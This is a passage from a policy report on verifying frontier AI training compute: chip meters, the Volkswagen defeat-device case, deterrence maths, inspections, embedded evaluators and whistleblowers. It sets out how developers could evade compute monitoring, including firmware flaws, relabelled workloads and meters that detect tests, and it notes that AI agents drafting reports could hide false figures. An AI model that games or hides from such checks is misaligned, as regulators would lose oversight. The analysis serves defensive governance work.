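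This kind of gate needs less physical protection than one meant to stop a defiant owner. A company that wanted to hide 30,000 chips would have to defeat the gate on all of them and keep every one away from inspectors. Even one chip found running at full speed without a valid licence would be evidence of an offence, whatever it was computing.

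## What would a profit-driven developer try, and when would it not pay?

A signed log or a lightly protected gate is enough only against a company that is afraid of getting caught. How strong the hardware has to be depends on what the company could gain by cheating, how likely it is to get caught, and what it would then lose. Even a fairly weak chip feature can make cheating not worth the risk if the penalty runs to billions of dollars, but a perfect meter won't do so if the penalty is small.

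### A company that cheats only in secret

Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, the kind of secret rule-breakers that Shavit's inspections are meant to deter. Courts can reach such a developer's bank accounts and data centres, and the police can find its officers. It has plenty of opportunity to cheat because it runs the chips itself or rents them. Its main constraint is that anyone it lets into the secret might report it, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to rely on a few trusted employees.

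A government cheating on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to the job. It might also have helped design the chips and so had a chance to plant weaknesses in them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware mechanisms may be most valuable where nobody can trust legal remedies. By the same reasoning, they are less valuable in a country with working courts. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that successful evasion could be very profitable, so a regulator shouldn't assume companies will make only half-hearted attempts.

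### What it would probably try first

Petrie and Aarne list four things a company might do: exploit flaws in firmware, tamper with a few chips, take advantage of unclear rules, or secretly change how its clusters are connected. They don't say which is most likely. The ranking below is a judgement based on how easily the company could pass off each tactic as innocent and how many people the tactic would require. It also includes misdescribing workloads, as in the earlier case of a developer that reported training as serving users.

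| Conduct, most likely first | Excuse if discovered | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unclear rules in its own favour | An honest disagreement about the law | Lawyers and a few engineers |
| Describing training as other work | A labelling mistake | Whoever runs the cluster and whoever writes the report |
| Linking clusters it declared separate | A configuration error | A few network engineers |
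| Exploiting a firmware flaw that lowers the count | Nobody noticed the bug | One or two specialists |
| Physically tampering with chips | None that is convincing | Technicians wherever the chips are |

It may be legal for a developer to read the counting rules in its own favour, and doing so can be worth a lot. The hypothetical project described earlier came to 9.5 × 10^25 operations under one set of rules and 1.45 × 10^26 under another, so the choice of rules determined whether it crossed the American threshold. Clearer rules would fix this problem, which no chip feature can solve.

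Firmware flaws are probably the most serious technical problem, because one flaw can affect every chip a company owns and very few people need to know about it. Physical tampering is much harder to do on a useful scale. To report a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as less than 10^26, a developer would have to hide at least 2 × 10^25 operations, the full output of 5,800 H100s over 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. At an hour per chip, tampering with them would take one technician about three years. A company could plausibly report a small number of chips as lost, as Petrie and Aarne note, but 5,800 is too many to explain that way.

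### The Volkswagen emissions case

Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one of the larger known examples of this type of deception. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty, and the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true.

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect. Its managers realised that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they directed engineers to write software that recognised the official emissions test. Regulators ran the test with the car driving in place on rollers, following a public sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it made the car meet the limits. On the road it cut the emissions controls back, and the cars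 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Some employees objected from the start. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that similar software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, could not go into the American cars in that form. That autumn, other engineers raised concerns with the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

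In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. Two senior managers heard this explanation, and each told the engineers to destroy the document illustrating it. The engineers then improved the software by having it check the steering wheel, which doesn't turn during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to cars already on the road through software updates and told customers the updates were improvements.

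The statement of facts describes the roles of six supervisors and various other employees but doesn't say how many people knew. Petrie and Aarne put the number involved at dozens. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted documents as the fraud came out, though some may have learned of the software only late. The company's American chief executive at first blamed "a couple of software engineers", according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. Volkswagen maintains in its *Annual Report 2024* that nobody on its management board knew until the summer of 2015.

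The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015 and covered some 585,000 cars in the United States. Outsiders exposed it by measuring cars' emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three vehicles for the International Council on Clean Transportation and found in 2014 that the two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. California's air regulator spent more than a year asking increasingly specific questions and running its own tests, while Volkswagen staff gave false explanations. Regulators then threatened not to certify the next year's cars. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told regulators that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted using the software two weeks later.

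Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists two earlier settlements, of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, which brought the American total to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. DW reported in 2025 that Volkswagen had put the worldwide cost at more than €30 billion. That year, a German court convicted four former managers and sent two of them to prison. Criminal trials were still going on in November 2026, according to *VW-Dieselskandal* (Brahmann, 2026).

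### Lessons for a certified compute meter

Volkswagen's software worked because it detected when a car was being tested. If an inspector always checks a chip's meter with the same calculation, a dishonest manufacturer could cheat in the same way. The inspector should vary the calculation, make it resemble ordinary training, and compare the meter's readings with an independent measurement during the chip's normal work. American authorities responded similarly to the Volkswagen fraud. The EPA announced new screening for such software within a week of accusing the company, and a settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the fraud.

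Attestation would not have revealed Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because the cars ran exactly the software the company had approved. An independent reviewer would have to recheck a meter's code after every update, since Volkswagen used updates to improve its cheating software.

A developer that buys its chips from NVIDIA would find it harder to cheat than Volkswagen did, because it doesn't write the firmware. But Petrie and Aarne note that Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. If those chips carried compute meters, Google would be responsible for both the meter and the training run, much as Volkswagen was responsible for both the car and its software. Regulators should require stricter outside review of meters on chips that developers design themselves.

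The case also casts some doubt on the idea that a company can trust only a handful of people with a secret. Volkswagen employees who disliked the software complained to their managers, and regulators heard about it from an employee only after nine years. One case can't show how often such secrets last, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on somebody revealing them early.

### When does cheating not pay?

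Petrie and Aarne argue that hardware is secure enough if getting around it costs most companies more than they would gain. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, had set out the underlying theory, in which people break the law when the expected benefit exceeds the expected punishment. For a company that cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if

p × S > G

where p is the chance of detection, S is the total sanction, and G is the gain. The total sanction is everything the company loses if it gets caught, including fines, damages, lost contracts and any profit it has to give back.

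Suppose understating a training run lets a developer avoid a licence review and release its model a few months early, for a gain of $500 million. If the total sanction is $2 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 25 per cent to make understating unprofitable.

Hardware doesn't have to supply all of this. If, for illustration, audits and insiders each had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the false report, the developer would escape both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. If h is the chance that hardware exposes the report, the developer escapes all three with probability 0.81 × (1 − h). Reducing that to 75 per cent requires an h of about 7 per cent, far below the 90 per cent that Shavit's inspection scheme is meant to achieve.

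The result depends heavily on the size of the sanction. The table keeps the gain at $500 million and includes fines of $1 million a day, the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

| Total sanction | Detection chance needed | Chance hardware must supply |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million ($1 million a day for 100 days) | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| $730 million ($1 million a day for two years) | 68% | 61% |
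| $1 billion (twice the gain) | 50% | 38% |
| $1.8 billion ($1 million a day for five years) | 27% | 10% |
| $2 billion | 25% | 7% |
| $5 billion | 10% | None |

With a sanction of $100 million, a developer certain to be caught would still come out $400 million ahead. A daily fine therefore won't deter the developer if the violation ends with a 100-day run. It works much better if the law treats each day that a false report stands uncorrected as a further violation, because the fine then grows until the company corrects the report. Lawmakers could add this rule in one sentence, and it would make more difference than years of work on the chips.

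The row for twice the gain reflects the general limit on fines for the federal crimes Volkswagen admitted, which is the greater of twice the gain or twice the loss to others. The loss in that case was very large, and prosecutors started from a figure of $8.5 billion, which gave a recommended range of $17 billion to $34 billion. They took about 20 per cent off the bottom of the range for cooperation and subtracted $11 billion for the company's settlements, leaving a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

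Volkswagen's criminal fine was less than a tenth of what the scandal cost it. A false compute report would probably not harm customers who had to be compensated, as Volkswagen's did, so the fine might be most of an AI developer's sanction. Penalties in a compute law therefore have to be large enough to deter on their own. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be trivial compared with a gain of this size.

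### Misjudged penalties and late confessions

The condition works only if managers know roughly what they stand to lose. Volkswagen says in its annual report that the staff handling the problem in 2015 expected manageable costs, similar to those in earlier cases involving other carmakers. This account suits the company's legal position, but if it is right, a $20 billion sanction had no deterrent effect because nobody expected it.

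Delay also weakens a penalty. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $2 billion payable in five years is worth about $1.24 billion now, so the required chance of detection rises from 25 to 40 per cent, and hardware would have to supply 26 per cent. Regular chip readings could help by exposing a false report sooner.

Once a company has cheated, it must decide whether to confess. In April 2014 a Volkswagen task force told a senior manager that the company could face substantial fines for each car, yet the concealment went on for another 16 months. Confessing would have made a penalty certain, whereas the company had some chance of avoiding one if it stayed silent. In the worked example, a developer that still has a 25 per cent chance of getting caught gains by confessing only if that cuts its sanction from $2 billion to less than $500 million. A discount like the 20 per cent Volkswagen got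 for cooperating would be far too small, so a compute law should offer a much larger one to developers that correct a false report before anyone asks about it.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies of corporate deterrence and found the most consistent effects where authorities combined several measures. That is some reason to add a modest hardware check to audits and reports from insiders, rather than rely on one large fine.

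### Are the checks independent?

The 7 per cent figure assumes that audits, insiders and hardware fail for unrelated reasons. This is doubtful if the same few people brief the auditors, decide who learns the secret and operate the chips. If audits and insiders always caught the same 10 per cent of cases, hardware would have to catch about 17 per cent. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using several layers of defence, but extra layers add little if one trusted employee can get past them all.

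Checks can also reinforce each other. In the Volkswagen case, road measurements led to questions, the answers led regulators to withhold approval, and an employee then told the truth. Multiplying separate probabilities leaves out this kind of chain. An odd meter reading may prove little by itself but still lead an auditor to the right data centre or give a worried engineer evidence to cite.

### Managers who gain personally

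The company pays the fine, but its managers decide whether to cheat. A manager who expects a $10 million bonus for an early release, and who would lose at most $5 million if caught, gains from cheating even if detection is certain.

Volkswagen's former managers paid little compared with what the scandal cost. Volkswagen's *Key events*, from its 2021 accounts, records settlements of €11.2 million with Martin Winterkorn, its former chief executive, and €4.1 million with Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi. Directors' and officers' insurers agreed to pay another €270 million. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* puts the damage attributed to Stadler at about €300 million and reports that a court has invalidated the shareholders' approval of his settlement.

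Prison is harder to insure against. The longest of the four German sentences was four and a half years, for a former head of diesel development, but it was imposed almost ten years after the fraud became public. A compute law could make personal responsibility clearer from the start by requiring a named officer to sign each report and making it a crime to sign one knowing it is false. A representative signed Volkswagen's applications to the EPA, but the signed statement covered only what the company as a whole knew and believed.

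### Races and companies with little to lose

In a close race between developers, a few months' lead may be worth more than any fine a court would impose. If the gain from cheating rises to $5 billion, a 25 per cent chance of detection deters it only if the sanction exceeds $20 billion. Taking away the time the developer gained may be more practical. If cheating brings a model out three months early and the penalty is a six-month ban on releasing it, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. With a 12-month ban, it has to exceed only 25 per cent. The ban also has to cover internal use, or the developer could keep much of its lead by using the model for its own research.

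Companies near bankruptcy are hard to deter for a different reason. A company's wealth limits how much any fine can hurt it, as Coffee (1981) pointed out in *No Soul to Damn*. For example, the engineering firm IAV pleaded guilty to joining Volkswagen's conspiracy. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with the firm, even a lenient reading of the sentencing guidelines gave a fine of $58 million to $116 million. Prosecutors settled for $35 million because a larger fine would have threatened the firm's survival.

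An AI start-up with $300 million left can't lose more than that, so it has a financial incentive to take a gamble worth $500 million, however large the official penalty. It may have spent most of its money on renting chips, leaving a court little to seize. The regulator could require such a company to post a bond or buy insurance before a large run, or require the cloud provider to withhold the chips until the company shows its permit.

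## What do courts, audits and whistleblowers add?

In the deterrence example, audits and insiders each had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a false compute report. Studies of corporate fraud suggest that the real chances may be lower. But courts, audits and whistleblowers can each do something that chips can't: a court can force a company to hand over its files, an inspector can find chips that the company never declared, and an employee can report a run that nobody was looking for. They can replace a good deal of hardware, but not the compute meter, because they are much worse than chips at measuring compute.

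### Subpoenas, false statements and orders to stop

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. A US agency with subpoena power can issue one without evidence of an offence. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate simply to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. If the company refuses to comply, the agency must ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

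Congress has to grant this power first. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill described earlier, would not give the Commerce Department its own subpoena power. The department could read the auditors' reports. The Attorney General could sue for penalties and then demand documents as part of the lawsuit, but that is a roundabout way to check a reported number.

The bill's ban on inaccurate statements would apparently not cover a false compute figure. A general federal law partly fills this gap by making it a crime to knowingly and wilfully tell a federal agency something materially false, punishable by up to five years in prison. It probably wouldn't apply to a report that a developer only posts on its website. A compute law should therefore make developers file the figure with the regulator, together with a signed list of every cluster they control. To hide 30,000 chips,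 a company would then have to lie to the government, whereas today it can simply not mention them. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission fine developers for incorrect answers to its formal requests for information.

Courts help most with authorisation, one of the three claims a regulator needs confirmed. The regulator knows whether it issued a permit, so any dispute will be about whether a run took place, when it started and how large it was. Testimony and internal emails can often settle the first two points. They are weaker evidence of size, because a court can only check the company's figure against somebody else's measurement.

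A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order to suspend a model would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, but courts could not suspend the provisional order in the meantime, except perhaps on constitutional grounds. The order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. To enforce the order against those models, officials would need to know where their weights and training data came from, which an operation count doesn't show. An unreported run wouldn't be enough to justify such an order, because the Secretary of Commerce has to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

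Punishment takes much longer. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty 16 months after it formally admitted using its software, and a company that denies everything can prolong a case for years. The government also normally has only five years to seek a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that this period starts when a fraud occurs, even if the agency discovers it later. Volkswagen's deception lasted nine years, longer than that limit. Treating each day that a false report stands as a new violation should help with the time limit too.

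For a company within reach of the police, court orders can do most of what a licence gate would do. They also reduce the need for neutral clusters and zero-knowledge proofs, because a judge can order everyone involved to keep the files confidential.

A court order is a poor way to obtain a capability that the chips lack, though. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded Apple's help with unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court had decided whether the government could force Apple to help. A regulator that asks a judge to make a chip company write metering firmware may run into the same unresolved argument. Requiring the meter by law in advance would be safer.

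### What makes a chip's record usable in court?

Anyone who offers a record as evidence in a US federal court has to show that it is what they say it is. Two rules that took effect in December 2017 made this easier for electronic records. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing, instead of testifying, that an electronic process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy of data matches the original, normally by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a chance to examine the record, and can still argue that it is wrong.

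A signed reading fits these rules well, but its signature can't show that the meter counts correctly. An engineer from the chip company or a testing laboratory would have to certify that it does. In a criminal trial the engineer might have to testify in person, because defendants have the right to confront the witnesses against them.

Courts restrict hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom, but they generally don't apply it to a machine's automatic output, because no person made a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court took this view of map coordinates that Google Earth generated. A developer's run identifiers and its labels for work, such as "serving", are statements by people, but the government can use a company's own statements against it. The number of readings shouldn't be an obstacle either. If 20,000 chips each sign an hourly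 reading for 100 days, they produce 48 million readings, but Rule 1006 allows a summary as long as the other side can examine the originals.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted the state's breath-alcohol machine, with conditions, after independent experts had examined its source code. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the court excluded results from machines calibrated without a required temperature check. One police sergeant had calibrated them, and the problem affected tests of more than 20,000 people. A mistake in the standard test for compute meters could similarly discredit readings from every chip.

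To be ready for such challenges, someone has to preserve:

- the reading exactly as the chip signed it, with separate counts for each number format;
- the chip's identity and its chain of certificates;
- the hash of the metering firmware, and the approved source code that matches it;
- the random number that shows when the chip signed the reading, and the time it arrived;
- the results of calibration tests and of inspections for tampering.

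The chip only has to include its identity, the firmware hash, the counts and the random number in each reading. The regulator and the chip company can store everything else, ideally for about ten years, because some frauds are discovered late.

Signatures may become easier to forge over that time. The White House has said that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography present no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But a company could still argue in 2034 that a signature dated 2027 was forged. The regulator could rebut this if it had published a single hash each day of all the readings it received, which would prove that they existed at the time.

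In 2025 the federal judiciary proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony but exempt simple instruments. A meter that counts operations has a fair chance of qualifying for the exemption. A classifier that infers training from patterns in power use almost certainly wouldn't qualify, so a regulator would do better to use it to choose whom to inspect than to prove a violation.

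### Scheduled and surprise inspections

Inspections are the best way to check completeness in any building the regulator knows about. In the earlier example, a developer that wanted to hide 2 × 10^25 operations needed the full output of about 5,800 H100s. If that many undeclared chips were among 50,000 in one data centre, an inspector who read 25 serial numbers at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This check would miss undeclared chips in a building the regulator didn't know about.

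There is good evidence that random inspections change how companies behave. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces in hazardous industries that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection. Their injury claims fell by 9.4 per cent compared with similar workplaces that the agency hadn't inspected. Most of those employers were probably careless rather than deceitful, so the effect on a company that is hiding something could be smaller.

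Surprise inspections are less important for counting chips than for checking what the chips are doing. A developer would have to disconnect and hide 725 eight-chip servers to remove 5,800 chips before a scheduled visit, but it could change the software in minutes. A signed log reduces the need for surprise, because the developer can't change last month's readings when it hears that inspectors are coming.

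The US Constitution limits surprise visits, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency doesn't need evidence against that particular business if it chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A published formula for choosing data centres and chips at random, like the one in Shavit's scheme, looks like such a plan.

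The exception is for closely regulated industries, where the owners can expect little privacy. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard that dismantled cars, set three conditions for inspections without a warrant:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The inspections need to be warrantless to work.
3. The law tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

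It would be risky to assume that AI development qualifies as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. AI doesn't have a long history of close regulation. A licensing law might eventually change that, and the government could argue that frontier models are at least as dangerous as junkyards, but a regulator should plan on getting warrants. It can request a warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

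A compulsory meter might also face a constitutional challenge. The nearest precedent is a federal rule that requires most long-distance truck drivers to use devices that automatically record their driving hours. A drivers' association argued that this was an unreasonable search, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the rule because trucking is closely regulated. In 2019, however, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made home-rental websites hand over detailed data about their hosts every month. Operation totals reveal much less than that host data. Bernabei and colleagues recommend that chips collect only a few essential items, such as weight snapshots or whether a run has passed a threshold, and leave out the training data. Following that advice should make a meter easier to defend in court and more acceptable to companies.

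With regular inspections, a domestic regulator can probably do without chips that report their own location, and without interlocks that trace data between runs.

### Do the auditors inside AI companies see compute records?

In 2026 several leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. At least one team of evaluators has seen figures for training compute, but there is no public sign that any team has checked such figures against the chips.

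That team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks at the company up to 29 October, worked the hours of about 2.5 full-time employees, and took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team reviewed data on training compute and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. From these data, METR concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. But Anthropic had supplied the data, and METR did not check them against the hardware itself.

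Outsiders can't easily check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the missing material. The company's letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off. A regulator with subpoena power could have compelled Anthropic to provide the material.

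On 15 October, while METR was still working on that assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish but may show to evaluators. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

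In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. An organisation can therefore see compute records only if OpenAI has agreed to it.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a deadline set by the White House. This follows a September accord that *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as self-regulation. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The published commitments concern model safety and internal controls and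 don't mention compute. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out large numbers of AI chips, are not among the six companies.

These evaluators were all hired to judge risk or to study the pace of research. A compute audit would be much more routine. An auditor would match serial numbers to purchase records, run test calculations on a few chips, and reconcile the signed readings with the reported total. The work would require far less access to secrets than METR had, and an ordinary accounting firm with a few engineers could probably do it.

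### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason not to find problems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

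The FRONTIER Act would prohibit auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and developers from making payment depend on the findings. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and could forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. The largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors, who could lose their licences for poor work. But the bill would protect these assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed.

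An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays an auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the factories then polluted less.

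An auditor who accepts a figure of 9.5 × 10^25 from a client that wants to stay below 10^26 is in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. The regulator should assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers, or it could employ them directly. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. With signed readings, the regulator could check the auditor's total against its own copy of the log without visiting the site again.

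### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Employees expose more fraud than auditors do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 per cent.

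Those figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same researchers, estimates that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The estimate comes from comparing how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others.

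Together, the two studies imply that employees expose roughly 6 per cent of all frauds and auditors about 3 per cent. If these rates replace the assumed 10 per cent each, hardware in the $2 billion example would need to provide a detection chance of about 18 per cent instead of 7. This estimate is rough because the studies cover different samples and most of the cases involved misleading investors. A false compute report might be even harder to detect, since it causes no losses for investors or journalists to investigate.

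Money makes a big difference to whether employees come forward. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, usually 15 to 30 per cent. These rewards are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds in the 2010 study, but only 14 per cent of those in industries where the rewards were rarely available. Employees who come forward also risk their jobs. In 82 per cent of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

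Whistleblowers are most useful for revealing clusters or training runs that the regulator didn't know about. They can also do the job of a workload classifier, since a person who runs a cluster knows whether it is training a model or serving users. No regulator can count on someone coming forward, so whistleblowers can supplement inspections but not replace them.

### Whistleblower protections for AI staff

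| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
| California's general labour law | Any employee | What they reasonably believe is a violation of law | Government agencies, or certain people inside the company |
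| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in some circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Senate bill, 2025) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security vulnerabilities and serious dangers | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the company |

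SB 53's special protection covers safety staff, who may know little about how much compute a run used. The engineers who operate the clusters and the accountants who pay for them would usually have to rely on California's general law. That law should protect employees who report an illegal statement about compute, but it helps less if the company exploited an unclear counting rule. None of the laws or bills in the table offers whistleblowers a reward.

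The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. It would set up a confidential channel for members of the public to report "critical safety incidents", such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, but its list of these incidents doesn't include false compute figures. The bill's clause overriding state laws covers transparency, audits and incident reports but doesn't mention retaliation against employees, so California's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force.

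A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whistleblowing from a breach of confidentiality. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

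The public accounts don't settle who is right or suggest that the dispute concerned compute, but they do point to a gap in the law. SB 53's list of people to whom safety staff may report doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. A federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not people who reveal one to an evaluator. Governments that want employees to talk to embedded evaluators should extend these protections to those conversations.

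### What if almost nobody knows the total?

At a large developer, very few people may know how much compute a training run used. Cluster engineers know which chips were busy, researchers know the model's size and how much data it trained on, and the finance department knows the cost. The person who compiles the report may be the only one who needs to combine this information.

Automation will probably further reduce the number of people who could notice a false report. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development to AI. If AI agents start the runs, move work between clusters and draft the compute report, there may be no engineer left to notice that the figures are wrong. A court could order the company to produce the agents' instructions and logs, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

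A tamper-evident log makes partial knowledge much more valuable. Take the developer that reported 80 per cent of its work as serving users when 80 per cent was training. Suppose a technician notices that one hall of "serving" chips is training a model, but has no idea how large the run is. If the regulator already holds the chips' signed readings and snapshot hashes, it could proceed like this:

1. The technician tells the regulator which hall and which week. No documents have to leave the building, so the company has less reason to claim a breach of confidentiality.
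2. The regulator finds the readings and snapshot hashes for those chips.
3. It demands the weights that match the hashes, with a subpoena or a warrant if necessary.
4. Inspectors compare the snapshots to confirm that the weights were changing.
5. The regulator adds up the signed operation counts and takes the total to court.

Without the log, the regulator would have to weigh one technician's recollection against the company's own scheduling records. The company might delete or rewrite those records once it heard about the complaint, as some Volkswagen employees did with theirs.

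The demand for weights could give the technician away by pointing to one hall and one week. To prevent this, the regulator could routinely request snapshots from several randomly chosen halls at the same time, even when it has no tip.

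## Is it enough that tampering leaves evidence?

A signed reading can be trusted only if the chip that produced it hasn't been altered, and the developer often has that chip in its own building. For a reporting rule, it is probably enough that tampering leaves marks, provided inspectors check enough chips and recognise the marks. Recognising them is the weak point, because seals have done badly in tests. Stronger protection is still necessary for the most valuable keys and for chips that must stop working when their owner defies the rules.

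### Seals, locks and self-erasing keys

Johnston led the team that tested seals at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory. His *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) explains that a lock delays an intruder and a burglar alarm calls the guards, but a seal only leaves evidence for someone to find later. A seal can therefore be easy to break as long as it is hard to repair.

Hardware protection can reveal tampering, resist it, or respond to it. A numbered seal across a server's cover is tamper-evident. A hard coating that makes a circuit difficult to reach is tamper-resistant. IBM's cryptographic coprocessor, a plug-in card that protects encryption keys, is tamper-responsive. According to IBM, the card's sensors trigger the immediate destruction of all keys and sensitive data when they detect tampering.

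FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, combines these protections in four levels. The table draws on a summary by the testing company atsec (2019) and on the plainer descriptions in *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), since retired, from NIST, the US standards agency.

| Level | Physical protection | What happens if someone opens the device |
|---|---|---|
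| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Nothing |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or pick-resistant locks | Evidence remains |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, with sensors on covers and doors | Opening a cover erases the secrets |
| 4 | Sensors all around the device, plus protection against induced faults | Any detected intrusion triggers a response |

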